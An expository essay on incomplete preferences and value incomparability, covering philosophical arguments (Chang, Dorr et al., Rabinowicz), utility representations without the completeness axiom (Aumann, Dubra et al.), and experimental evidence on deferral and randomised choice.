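The principle has some appeal, since only one of the two careers has any claim to be better. But it is meant to hold for comparisons of every kind, and *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) shows that it gives absurd results for weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. Similarly, the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it isn't determinately false that the two together are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are. The statue must then contain some of the crown but not all of it. Other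 philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but without it Broome has shown only that vagueness is one possible explanation.

Chang objects that people treat hard comparisons differently from borderline cases. Suppose Jack has to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, on a list of bald men or a list of men who are not bald. Jack knows everything about Herbert's hair and nothing depends on which list he chooses, so he might as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert on the other list, they have no reason to argue. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they have plenty to argue about, and tossing a coin would not settle the disagreement. This is true even if they weigh the qualities involved differently, because people argue about weights too. A philosopher who values originality above clarity, for example, can give reasons for doing so.

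Chang allows that there may be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases are open to real argument, but says nobody has yet explained it. Lawyers might answer that they deal with it daily, since "reasonable care" is vague and courts hear reasons on both sides of a borderline case. Chang would say that something is at stake in court, and she agrees that if taxes depended on baldness, people would have reasons for where to draw the line. Her test therefore works best for idle questions like the one about Mozart, and tells us less about a safety rule, where something is always at stake.

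### The denial that unranked pairs are possible

Dorr and colleagues reject Broome's principle but agree with his conclusion, arguing from how comparative words work in general. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds valid, but if the two papers were unranked, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The inference sounds just as good with "beautiful", "interesting" or even an invented adjective. It doesn't sound valid with relations that everyone agrees leave pairs unranked, such as being part of something. Nobody would infer from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

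A believer in unranked pairs might say that the inference only seems valid because we assume two things are comparable whenever we compare them. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the comparison after "if", where a speaker's assumptions usually still show. Anyone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. Suppose that Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate, and someone says "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−." It would be strange to reply that the speaker had wrongly assumed the papers were comparable.

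If Dorr and colleagues are right about liking as well as goodness, Maria has described herself inconsistently. She doesn't like the front row more than the dinner, so she must like the dinner at least as much as the front row. She doesn't like the dinner more than the back row, so she must like the back row at least as much as the dinner. It follows that she likes the back row at least as much as the front row, which she denies. Dorr and colleagues regard apparent gaps as borderline cases, so they would presumably say that one of her denials is neither clearly true nor clearly false. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl extend their view to preference, credence and choice.

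One set of arguments against value incomparability uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to these arguments and maintains that incomparability remains possible.

Even if English comparatives never leave a pair unranked, an economist can define a relation that does. Dorr and colleagues accept this, and say only that a phrase for such a relation is not a true comparative. Logicians, for instance, call one claim "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, which leaves many pairs of claims unranked. The symbol ≽ can be a technical term of this kind, which holds between two options only when a person determinately prefers the first or is determinately indifferent between them.

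Their view also supports using a single utility number less than it might seem to. They hold that even when words are vague, either a statement or its negation is true, so one of Maria's possible complete rankings is correct. But if it is indeterminate which ranking is correct, an economist who gives the dinner a score is still assuming something that Maria's preferences don't determine.

### Gaps in value and gaps in preference

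The discussion so far has covered both what is better and what a person prefers, because the small-improvement argument has the same form for both. But a gap in one does not imply a gap in the other. A patient may have no preference between two pills that differ in value because she hasn't read that one of them causes headaches. Someone else may strongly prefer being a clarinettist to being a lawyer while accepting that neither career is better.

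Wlodek Rabinowicz bases his theory of value on the difference between preferences that reason requires and those it permits. One option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either one. If careers in music and law are on a par, a young woman may prefer music and her brother law without either making a mistake. Reason requires both to prefer law with a pay rise to law without one, but she may still prefer music to law with the rise.

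A person can take four attitudes to two options: prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent between them, or neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Any one or more of these attitudes might be rationally permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. Incomparability could be the case in which only the fourth attitude is permissible. Rabinowicz presents the fifteen as logical possibilities and grants that other considerations may rule some out.

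Dorr and colleagues object to one of the fifteen value relations that Rabinowicz's account allows. In this case, we may rationally prefer X to Y or be indifferent, but we may not prefer Y. On his account, X is at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X, yet X is not better, because we are not rationally required to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result, but Dorr and colleagues think it contradicts what "better" means. He could rule this case out and still keep his definition of parity.

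If Rabinowicz is right about parity, the brother and sister can each rank every career, even though some careers are neither better than, worse than nor equal to others. Raz's example therefore does not by itself support pjeby's claim that people's preferences form only a partial order. For that, pjeby needs the older argument from Raiffa and de Sousa, and evidence of real people whose preferences follow the pattern. Johan Gustafsson, however, argues that if Chang's reasoning works for value, it also works for preference, and gives us a fourth attitude besides preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent. Chang herself says that those three attitudes do not cover all the ways a person can regard two options.

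When two options seem unranked, ignorance is also a weaker explanation if the ranking is by preference than if it is by value. A student can easily be wrong about which career would be better for her, but it is harder for her to be wrong about which one she now prefers. She may, however, not have thought about it enough to have a preference.

### What a modeller should do with the gap

Someone recording another person's preferences, or the value of several public projects, will treat a pair of unranked options differently depending on why they are unranked.

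If the cause is ignorance, the modeller should look for the missing fact. The patient needs the leaflet that mentions headaches, and the student might spend a summer in a law office. When the fact is impossible or impractical to find, defenders of a single number have a good case. The modeller can estimate which option is better and revise that estimate as evidence comes in, which misrepresents nothing as long as the modeller calls it an estimate.

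If the careers are incomparable or on a par, no fact is missing, and the honest course is to leave the pair unranked. A modeller who accepts parity would want to mark the pair "on a par" rather than leave it blank. In Chang's view, an ordinary partial order leaves out part of a person's attitude to such options. The mark would show that the options are still comparable, and that a large enough improvement in the legal career would make it better than the musical one. Under the Pareto rule, by contrast, no increase in your score in state A can rank A above state B unless my score in A also rises to 10.

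If the comparison is vague, the modeller can store all the admissible rankings as a set of utility functions, for example one for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and report a preference only when they all agree. This method also suits Rabinowicz's account, where the rankings belong to different reasonable people, and that of Dorr and colleagues, for whom one complete ranking is correct but it is indeterminate which. A modeller who instead picks a single weight will report that music is better even after the rise if w = 0.45, or that law was better all along if w = 0.55. Either report follows correctly from the scores, but a reader who sees only the final numbers can't tell that the choice of weight decided the result.

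The modeller can ask the student further questions to find out which treatment fits. If she says that a summer in a law office would decide it, she lacks information. If she has tried both careers and a larger rise would win her over, Raz's complete incomparability looks unlikely, and parity or vagueness looks more plausible. Chang's test may then separate those two. A student who sees nothing left to argue about should be content to let a coin toss fix the weight. If she objects that the weight is what she is trying to work out, the modeller should not fix it for her.

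## What a single number keeps and discards

A modeller who gives every option a number fills the gaps in a person's ranking, and can usually do so in several ways. Suppose a patient can have a higher dose of a drug (a), a lower dose of the same drug (b), an operation by an experienced surgeon (c), or the same operation by a trainee (d). She prefers a to b and c to d, but has no ranking of either dose against either operation, so four of the six pairs are unranked.

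### Six lists from two rankings

The hospital's software needs one list from best to worst, without ties. Six lists agree with both of the patient's rankings. The table shows which treatment each list puts higher in the four pairs she left unranked.

| List, best first | a or c | a or d | b or c | b or d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a | a | b | b |
| a, c, b, d | a | a | c | b |
| a, c, d, b | a | a | c | d |
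| c, a, b, d | c | a | c | b |
| c, a, d, b | c | a | c | d |
| c, d, a, b | c | d | c | d |

Every list contains the patient's two rankings and four comparisons she never made. Picking one of the six lists at random takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information (one bit is the result of one coin toss), and none of it comes from her. If the software allowed ties, 13 lists would fit her rankings, and the arbitrary information would grow to about 3.7 bits.

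Five of the six lists put a above d, but the patient has said nothing to suggest that the lists are equally likely, so this count doesn't show that she probably prefers the higher dose to the trainee's operation. If she turned out to want surgery whoever performed it, only the last list would fit.

pjeby claimed that turning a partial order into a total order loses information. Strictly speaking, both of her rankings survive in every list. What disappears is the difference between the comparisons she made and the ones somebody invented. The list a, b, c, d agrees with 40 different partial orders, from one in which she has ranked nothing to one in which she has ranked all six pairs. A doctor who sees only the list can't tell which of them is hers.

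If the hospital runs out of the higher dose, the lower dose is next on the list. The patient might want the experienced surgeon instead, but the doctor has no reason to ask her. Marking each comparison she made would prevent this mistake, but four numbers alone can't show which comparisons those were.

### Filling the gaps without contradiction

Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order has at least one total order that agrees with it, called a linear extension. With a finite number of options, you can build one step by step, starting with an unranked pair such as b and c and putting b above c. Then b and everything above it must rank above c and everything below it. In the patient's case, this fills all four gaps and gives the list a, b, c, d. Putting b above c can't create a cycle, because that would require c to have ranked above b already.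 If gaps remain, the same step fills the next one. For infinitely many options, the proof also needs an assumption from set theory.

The theorem helps defenders of the single number because anyone with consistent preferences can complete them without giving up a ranking she already holds. But if she hasn't ranked b and c, she can complete her preferences with either one above the other, so consistency alone never settles an unranked pair. The rankings that all these completions, or linear extensions, share are therefore exactly the ones she started with.

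A few lists are often enough to recover those rankings. The lists a, b, c, d and c, d, a, b both put a above b and c above d but disagree about every other pair, so together they record the patient's preferences exactly. In *Partially Ordered Sets*, Dushnik and Miller credit Szpilrajn with proving the extension theorem and define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of lists needed to record it this way. The patient's preferences have dimension two, while a total order has dimension one.

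### A number with a one-way meaning

Lists are enough if the result of every treatment is certain. Under risk, the spacing between the numbers matters too, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines that spacing only for people with complete preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remark that it is "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid is an appropriate idealisation.

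*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a similar theory without that axiom. In one example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. He prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed, but he may be unwilling to name the exact odds at which he would switch.

If such a person prefers x to y, then Aumann's utility function gives u(x) > u(y), but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. Suppose tea scores 1, cocoa 0.5 and coffee 0. A lottery with a 55 per cent chance of tea and a 45 per cent chance of coffee scores 0.55, more than the cocoa, though he may have no preference between them. We can infer from the scores only that he doesn't prefer the cocoa.

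Defenders of the single number therefore have a good argument, because someone who always takes the option with the highest one-way utility never takes one option while preferring another on offer. For instance, any of the six lists would lead the patient to a or c, and she prefers no other treatment to either. One number per treatment is enough if she only needs an acceptable treatment, but not if a doctor wants to tell her which treatments are acceptable, because the highest score identifies only one of them.

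### A set of utilities that must agree

In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Forty years later, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used sets of functions to represent the preferences themselves. For lotteries p and q and a set U of utility functions, their multi-utility representation is

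p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. Two functions are enough for the cocoa drinker:

| | Tea | Cocoa | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

A lottery between tea and coffee has an expected utility equal to the chance of tea. At 25 per cent, the cocoa has the higher utility under both functions, and at 75 per cent the lottery does. At 50 per cent, the lottery has the higher utility under u₁ and the cocoa under u₂, so he has no ranking of the two. Raising the chance to 55 per cent improves the lottery, but the two functions still give opposite rankings. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist has the same pattern.

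In an earlier draft with the same title, signed Manolo (2002), Dubra and colleagues trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" but did not develop it. They also criticize one-way utilities because nobody can work back from one to the preferences behind it, although this is possible with a set of functions.

Their theorem requires transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. This continuity condition requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries the two sequences approach. There need not be odds at which the drinker is indifferent. Under these conditions, a suitable set of functions exists whenever the number of possible prizes is finite, and in many infinite cases too. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*,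 Leonetti (2022) showed that when each lottery has finitely many possible prizes, the result holds if the prizes across all lotteries could be numbered one, two, three and so on, and can fail if there are too many to number.

The set is also unique in the relevant sense. Adding a third function with cocoa at 0.5 would change nothing, because it agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other. Adding one with cocoa at 0.7 would widen the gap and misdescribe the drinker. The outer functions therefore show which comparisons he can't make, but not why. Leonetti observes that the set may describe one person who is unsure of his future tastes, or a group whose members each have a complete ranking. The set also doesn't determine which drink to choose when the functions disagree.

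### Sen's range of weights

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Amartya Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. The Pareto rule gives no grounds for condemning the fire, because Nero gained from it. To condemn it, a utilitarian must first decide how Nero's well-being compares with everyone else's.

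Sen's solution was to allow a range of weights and to call one outcome better only if it is better under every weighting in that range. Suppose the fire gave Nero 10 units of well-being and took 5 from each of a million Romans. Even if one of Nero's units counted for as much as 100 of a citizen's, his gain would be 1,000 against a loss of 5 million. The fire would be justified only if his units counted for more than 500,000 times as much as theirs. The Pareto rule cannot rank the fire against no fire because it is equivalent to allowing every positive weight, however absurd.

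A narrower range of weights ranks more pairs of options, and a single set of weights ranks them all. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions. They help less in choosing between two clinics that would benefit different groups by similar amounts.

Replacing well-being with measurable goods such as health, wealth and education leaves a similar problem. Pivato cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that anyone who wants a complete ranking must then combine the goods into one index. This requires deciding how much health counts against education, rather than how much one person's well-being counts against another's.

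### One number without fixed weights

The LessWrong thread used "linear" loosely. Mathematicians call any total order linear, whereas economists may use "linear utility" for a weighted sum, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results. A weighted sum is only one way to get a single number.

Suppose a nurse can divide a scarce painkiller between two patients in three ways. The plans give them (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) hours of relief. With weight w on the first patient and 1 − w on the second, the plans score

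10w, 10(1 − w) and 4

Suppose three plans give two patients (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) hours, and we score each plan by a weighted sum, with weight w on the first patient's hours and 1 − w on the second's. The first two plans score 10w and 10(1 − w), at least one of which is 5 or more, while the even plan always scores 4. No value of w picks the even plan, because (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two plans, which passes through (5, 5). If the even plan gave each patient six hours, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would pick it. A utility equal to the smaller of the two patients' hours does pick (4, 4), since it scores the three plans 0, 0 and 4.

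A defender of weighted sums could suggest tossing a coin between the two lopsided plans, which would give each patient an average of five hours instead of four. But one patient would certainly get nothing. The nurse may reasonably care about that, and a weighted sum of hours doesn't account for it.

Using the smaller entry also has a serious drawback, because it ignores everything the better-off patient gets. Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, describe a society that considers only its poorest member. If he lives on 400 grams of rice a day, no amount of food for millions of others would justify cutting his ration to 390 grams.

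Adding the square roots of the hours avoids both extremes. The lopsided plans then score about 3.2 and the even plan scores 4, but a plan that gave (3.9, 1000) would have the highest score, about 33.6. Under this method, the exchange rate between the patients depends on how much relief each already has. Showing that fixed exchange rates are wrong therefore rules out weighted sums, but does not by itself rule out using a single number.

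### Complete rankings that no number fits

Some people have a complete ranking that no utility function can represent. The official who put lives before money could use a formula because lives come in whole numbers. No formula would work if she instead ranked water supplies by purity, which varies continuously, and considered cost only when two supplies were equally pure.

The economist Gérard Debreu explained why no real-valued utility can represent a ranking that puts purity first and uses cost only to break ties. At each level of purity, a cheap supply must score higher than an expensive one, which leaves an interval between their scores. The intervals for different levels can't overlap, because a purer supply must score higher than a less pure one whatever they cost. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of purity needs a fraction of its own. But there are more levels of purity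 than fractions, because all the fractions can be arranged in a numbered sequence and the points on a continuous scale can't.

A multi-utility representation based on expected utility can't represent lexical priority over two continuous goods either. McCarthy and colleagues show that such a representation requires a continuity condition, and lexical priority violates even a weaker condition that Aumann used.

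In practice, the official's instruments measure purity to a limited number of decimal places, so she has only a finite number of levels to rank and could find a formula that fits. Debreu's result therefore matters more for the theory than for her office. It shows that some complete rankings cannot be represented by a single utility number, even though economists often move from one to the other without comment.

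Rusonik and colleagues use an ordered list of totals instead of one number. A planner might first compare the total score for health and nutrition, and turn to self-fulfilment only to break a tie. She could then reduce some people's food to provide medicine for others, but never to provide art classes. Her ranking is complete. Rusonik and colleagues admit that completeness is "notoriously problematic" in social choice, but they argue that decisions have to be made and that it is better to see them in the model than to leave them unspecified. That is a strong reason to write down how one fills a gap, but not to present the result as something the people affected already preferred.

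### When two rules apply

pjeby draws an analogy to predicate dispatch, a programming technique in which the most specific rule takes precedence. One rule is more specific than another if its condition implies the other's, but implication is only a partial order, so some rules may not be rankable against each other.

Suppose a hospital program has one rule to give aspirin to patients who have had a heart attack, and another to withhold it from patients who have had a stomach ulcer. A patient who has had both meets both conditions, and neither condition implies the other, so a dispatch program that checks for ambiguity will stop and report the clash. If the programmer had given the rules priorities of 7 and 5, the program would prescribe aspirin, and the prescription would look the same as one for a patient who had never had an ulcer. Twenty such rules make 190 pairs, so the programmer is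 unlikely to have thought of every clash.

If a program reports that a rule for giving aspirin conflicts with a rule for withholding it, the doctor may think of an option that neither rule mentions, such as giving aspirin with a drug that protects the stomach. pjeby thought people handle conflicting preferences this way. If the program instead ranks "give" above "withhold", nothing prompts a search for other options.

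The analogy is limited because predicate dispatch ranks rules by how specific they are, not by how much anyone cares about the results. It illustrates what can happen to a gap in someone's preferences, but it isn't evidence that people have such gaps. Priority numbers also don't have to hide the conflict between rules. The programmer could use them to choose an action and still have the program record every case in which two rules applied. The conflict is hidden only if the program keeps the numbers and discards the conditions.

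### Converting at the last moment

One participant in the thread accepted that a single number loses information, but replied that the loss happens "just in time", when somebody has to decide. Until then, the decision-maker can store a separate utility for each result in each possible state of the world. For a patient with a chest infection, the table might look like this:

| | Bacterial infection | Viral infection |
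|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 10 | 2 |
| Rest and fluids | 4 | 6 |

Neither treatment is better in both states. If p is the probability of a bacterial infection, the antibiotic has an expected utility of 2 + 8p and rest has 6 − 2p, so the antibiotic is better when p is above 0.4. A doctor who starts at p = 0.3 would recommend rest. If a test then raised p to 0.9, she could recalculate from the table and recommend the antibiotic. She could not do this if she had stored only the earlier scores of 4.4 and 5.4.

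Late conversion therefore preserves how a choice depends on the facts, but not gaps in the patient's preferences, because each cell already contains a single number. If she can't rank a quick recovery with nausea against a slow one without it, whoever filled in the table has ranked them for her, long before the moment of choice.

A defender can repair this by storing a set of utility functions and reducing them to a single number only when someone must act. This preserves every gap in the preferences until the decision, which addresses pjeby's complaint about information lost in storage. Someone must still choose between options that the functions rank differently. An arbitrary choice may be harmless if it is recorded as arbitrary, though a series of such choices raises the separate question of money pumps.

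### Scoring the chosen act 1

Another participant argued that a utility function can reproduce any computable behaviour. Given any model that predicts what an agent will do, one can assign the predicted act a utility of 1 and every other act 0, so the agent always maximises utility. When pjeby asked how a utility function could represent indecision, the same participant answered that one could assign high utility to indecisive behaviour. Pausing, asking a friend and looking for another option can all have a utility of 1.

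This is correct as a claim about behaviour, but the scores add no information to the model. Suppose the patient chooses the higher dose, so that a scores 1 and b, c and d score 0. Now c and d have the same score, even though she prefers the experienced surgeon (c) to the trainee (d). If the hospital then runs out of the higher dose, we can't predict her next choice from the scores. Her partial order at least rules out d, because c is still available.

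The method also works for the stamp collector who pays to trade in a circle. At each step, her next swap scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Since it fits consistent and inconsistent people equally well, it can't show that anyone has a complete ranking. The participant who proposed it suggested that a utility-based model need not be much longer than the shortest model of the same behaviour. Even so, the original model still makes all the predictions.

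### Doubt about a ranking and the absence of one

A third reply was to attach a spread to each utility. If two options have similar expected utilities and both are very uncertain, the agent has a reason to gather information before choosing. pjeby objected that this would need a second system to manage the uncertainty, and then a third to manage the second. But gathering information is another act with an expected utility, so the basic calculation can handle it without a second system. The agent still can't spend forever calculating whether to keep calculating.

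Giving each option its own spread can make a clear preference look doubtful. Suppose the patient doesn't know how well the drug will suit her. If it suits her badly, the higher dose has a utility of 4 and the lower dose 3. If it suits her well, the utilities are 8 and 7. If both cases are equally likely, the higher dose has a utility of 6 ± 2 and the lower dose 5 ± 2. These ranges overlap even though the higher dose is better in both cases.

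To keep that ranking, the modeller has to attach probabilities to whole utility functions, one for the case where the drug suits her badly and one for the case where it suits her well. Dubra and colleagues use a similar set of functions, but without probabilities. If the experienced surgeon's operation is worth 5.5 in both cases, one function ranks it above the higher dose and the other ranks it below. On average, the higher dose is worth 6 and the operation 5.5.

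If the patient is unsure about the drug, that average is a sensible estimate. The model also gives the value of a trial dose. If she could find out first, she would choose the operation in the bad case and the higher dose in the good one, for an average of 6.75, so the information is worth up to 0.75.

But she may know exactly what each treatment would do and still have no ranking between them. The two functions might then stand for two ways of weighing a scar against a daily pill. No trial dose could reveal which is correct, and a probability of one half for each would describe nothing about her. Averaging the functions would assign her a preference for the drug that she doesn't have.

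Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) draw a similar distinction between people who are intrinsically unable to rank some options and people who have complete preferences that an observer can identify only in part. The observer may write down the same set of utility functions in both cases. Better questions should shrink the set when the person's preferences are complete, but not when the person is unable to rank the options, unless the questions themselves lead the person to form new preferences.

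Small improvements offer another way to tell doubt about a ranking from the absence of one. A patient who is in doubt and acts on her average estimate will choose the operation once it is worth slightly more than 6. A patient with no ranking still prefers neither option across a range of improvements. However, people in doubt rarely calculate averages, so someone who is unmoved by a small improvement may have no ranking or may be unsure what it is.

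## Evidence on whether people's preferences have gaps

Most experiments on choice can't detect a gap in someone's preferences, because they make people choose. If Maria has to choose between the concert and dinner with her brother, she will pick one, and an economist who assumes that her preferences are complete will record that she prefers it. Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that someone with complete preferences could have made any choice that an undecided person makes.

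### What can look like a gap

One possibility is indifference, which an experimenter can identify by letting people choose several things at once. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets subjects select more than one item from a menu, but they lose some cash if they end up taking an item they hadn't selected. Someone who likes two of three items equally, and more than the third, should therefore select those two.

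Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete preferences. But random error is hard to rule out, because people also change their answers when they are tired or have misread the screen.

People may also make up a preference on the spot. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues with two options that differed on two criteria. Of the 104 subjects who chose between the options, 48 per cent took the first. Another 170 subjects did a matching task, supplying the figure that would make the two options equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers favoured the first. If everyone had arrived with a ranking and reported it accurately, the method of asking should have made little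 difference.

To find gaps in people's preferences, an experimenter has to offer an alternative to choosing between two options and give people who do have a preference a reason not to take that alternative.

### Paying to wait

*Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) describes an experiment in which people could pay to postpone a choice. Subjects attended two sessions a week apart and chose between a sure sum of money and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. At the first session, they could either commit to one option and get a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose at the second.

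Suppose Maria has to choose between €10 for certain and a coin toss for €4 or €20, and gets a small bonus if she commits now instead of waiting. If she is indifferent between the two, she should commit now, since either option with the bonus is better than waiting. If she waits anyway, a small improvement to each option was not enough to settle her choice, as in Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist.

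Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". In an earlier version of the study, *Are preferences incomplete?*, two-thirds of the subjects whose choices fitted the underlying theory had some gaps in their preferences. Danan adds that preferences were about equally incomplete for safer and riskier lotteries.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between having a gap and wanting to keep one's options open. Maria might have a complete ranking today and still wait, because by next week she will know whether her car needs a repair. If it does, she will want the sure €10, and otherwise she will want to gamble. She would be waiting for information, like the patient who pays for a trial dose before choosing a treatment. The week brought no news about the lotteries, so subjects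 could learn only about their own tastes or circumstances, but we can't tell from the experiment which they had in mind.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl instead gave subjects 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls, and each time a subject could choose urn A, choose urn B, or let a fair random device decide. Each subject first picked a winning colour, red or black, and drawing a ball of that colour from the chosen urn paid €15. Urn A's contents were known and went from 100 red balls to none in steps of five over the 21 choices. Urn B always held the same unknown mixture.

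Someone who bets on red and thinks Urn B holds 45 red balls will prefer A when it holds more than 45 and B when A holds fewer. She can be indifferent only once. But someone who thinks Urn B might hold anything from 30 to 60 red balls may have no ranking in the five cases where A holds between 35 and 55. The economist Truman Bewley represented such a person by one utility function u and a set Π of probabilities:

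p ≽ q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every π in Π

Dubra and colleagues' representation has the same form, but there the utilities vary and the probabilities are fixed.

About half the subjects used the random device more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the device more than once, which suggests that the earlier subjects were not just careless.

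Some of those subjects may have liked randomising. A person with complete preferences might dislike unknown odds so much that she prefers a coin toss between the urns to either urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to distinguish this explanation from gaps in preferences. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports that half of those who had randomised repeatedly would never pay a small amount to do so, and about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl thought the first group had gaps and the second liked randomising. On those figures, roughly a quarter of all subjects had gaps.

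Danan and Ziegelmeyer took willingness to pay as evidence of a gap, while Cettolin and Riedl took it as evidence against one. Both could be right, because an undecided person may form a preference during a week's wait, but a coin toss won't help her form one. Still, willingness to pay does not show a gap without a theory of what the subject is paying for. The gaps in the urn experiment also came from a missing fact, so anyone could have filled them by looking inside Urn B.

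Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, removed that source of doubt by using known odds. They studied 148 students at the University of California, Irvine. In one question, students compared a coin toss for $20 or nothing with a sure sum that rose over 19 rows. In each row, they gave a number from 0 to 10 that set the probability of getting each option. Under expected utility, a student could want to mix the options in at most one row, where she was indifferent. On this question, 72 per cent of students mixed them in several rows, on average where the sure sum was between $5.30 and $11.90. Across three such questions, 79 per cent did so at least once.

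Indifference can't explain ranges this wide, because someone who is indifferent between the coin toss and $6 must prefer $11 to the coin toss. Agranov and Ortoleva also doubt that noise explains them, since students' numbers usually changed in an orderly way from row to row. But they accept that a student with complete preferences might mix because she likes a mixture better than either option, which violates independence but not completeness. She might also mix to avoid blaming herself for a bad result.

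The results also depended on how subjects could randomise. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects rarely used a 50-50 draw to choose between a risky prospect and a sure payment, whereas most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students randomised in a similar choice when they could set the odds. Someone who leans slightly one way may not want even odds, or people setting odds on a scale from 0 to 10 may be drawn to the middle. Whatever the reason, we can't treat the width of a student's range as the size of a gap in their preferences.

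In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce. Choices outside that set indicate that a subject can't rank the options. They report that when choices violated expected utility theory, even flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain them. They conclude that people randomise because of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Choices that complete preferences can't explain are better evidence of gaps than randomising alone, though the evidence here comes from bets with uncertain odds.

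### Putting off a purchase

Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, couldn't decide between two attractive ones and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. The researchers wanted to know whether people who can put off a choice, as Schelling did, contradict themselves less than people who have to choose.

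In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, 282 subjects saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. 128 of the subjects had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other 154 could click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset. Deferring cost winners £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and changing an earlier choice cost them £4 or £6.

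About a third of the subjects who could defer did so at least once. Of the subjects who had to choose, 57 per cent made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer, counting only the headsets they chose. The difference was statistically significant when the two experiments were combined (p = 0.018), but not in either one alone.

However, someone who makes fewer choices has fewer opportunities to contradict herself, and a subject who always deferred would pass the test. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate at which random choices from the same menus would pass. That rate was almost zero for people who had to choose and about 10 per cent for those who could defer. The adjusted scores were 57 and 61 per cent respectively, so most of the difference disappeared.

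A personality questionnaire gives stronger support for gaps in preferences. Among the most indecisive third of subjects, 47 per cent were consistent when they had to choose and 78 per cent when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. We would expect this if forced choices cause contradictions mainly among people who lack a ranking. A model with incomplete preferences also fitted the behaviour of over 80 per cent of those who deferred better than utility maximisation did, although it fitted only 30 per cent of them perfectly.

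Some deferrals had causes other than a gap in preferences. In the first experiment, 58 subjects deferred at least once when the menu had only one headset, so they had nothing to rank. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these subjects out of the main analysis. Subjects in that experiment could also try the headsets before their final choice, which gave them a reason to wait. Subjects in the second experiment didn't have this option but deferred about as often.

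Subjects who had to choose became more consistent with practice, even though they learned nothing new about the headsets. The odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each menu. Perhaps the subjects were discovering what they had wanted all along, or perhaps they were forming a ranking by choosing and then sticking to it. A defender of complete preferences would favour the first explanation and a critic the second, but the choices fit either explanation.

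### Saying "I don't know"

The simplest method is to ask people whether they can rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, did this with 639 people online. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank them equally, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". They knew that an algorithm might later use their rankings to choose a gamble for them, and that it would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know". They therefore had a reason to rank the gambles only when they thought the ranking represented their preferences.

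Over 50 comparisons, 39 per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Those who did gave this answer for an average of 3.3 pairs, and it made up only about 3 per cent of all answers.

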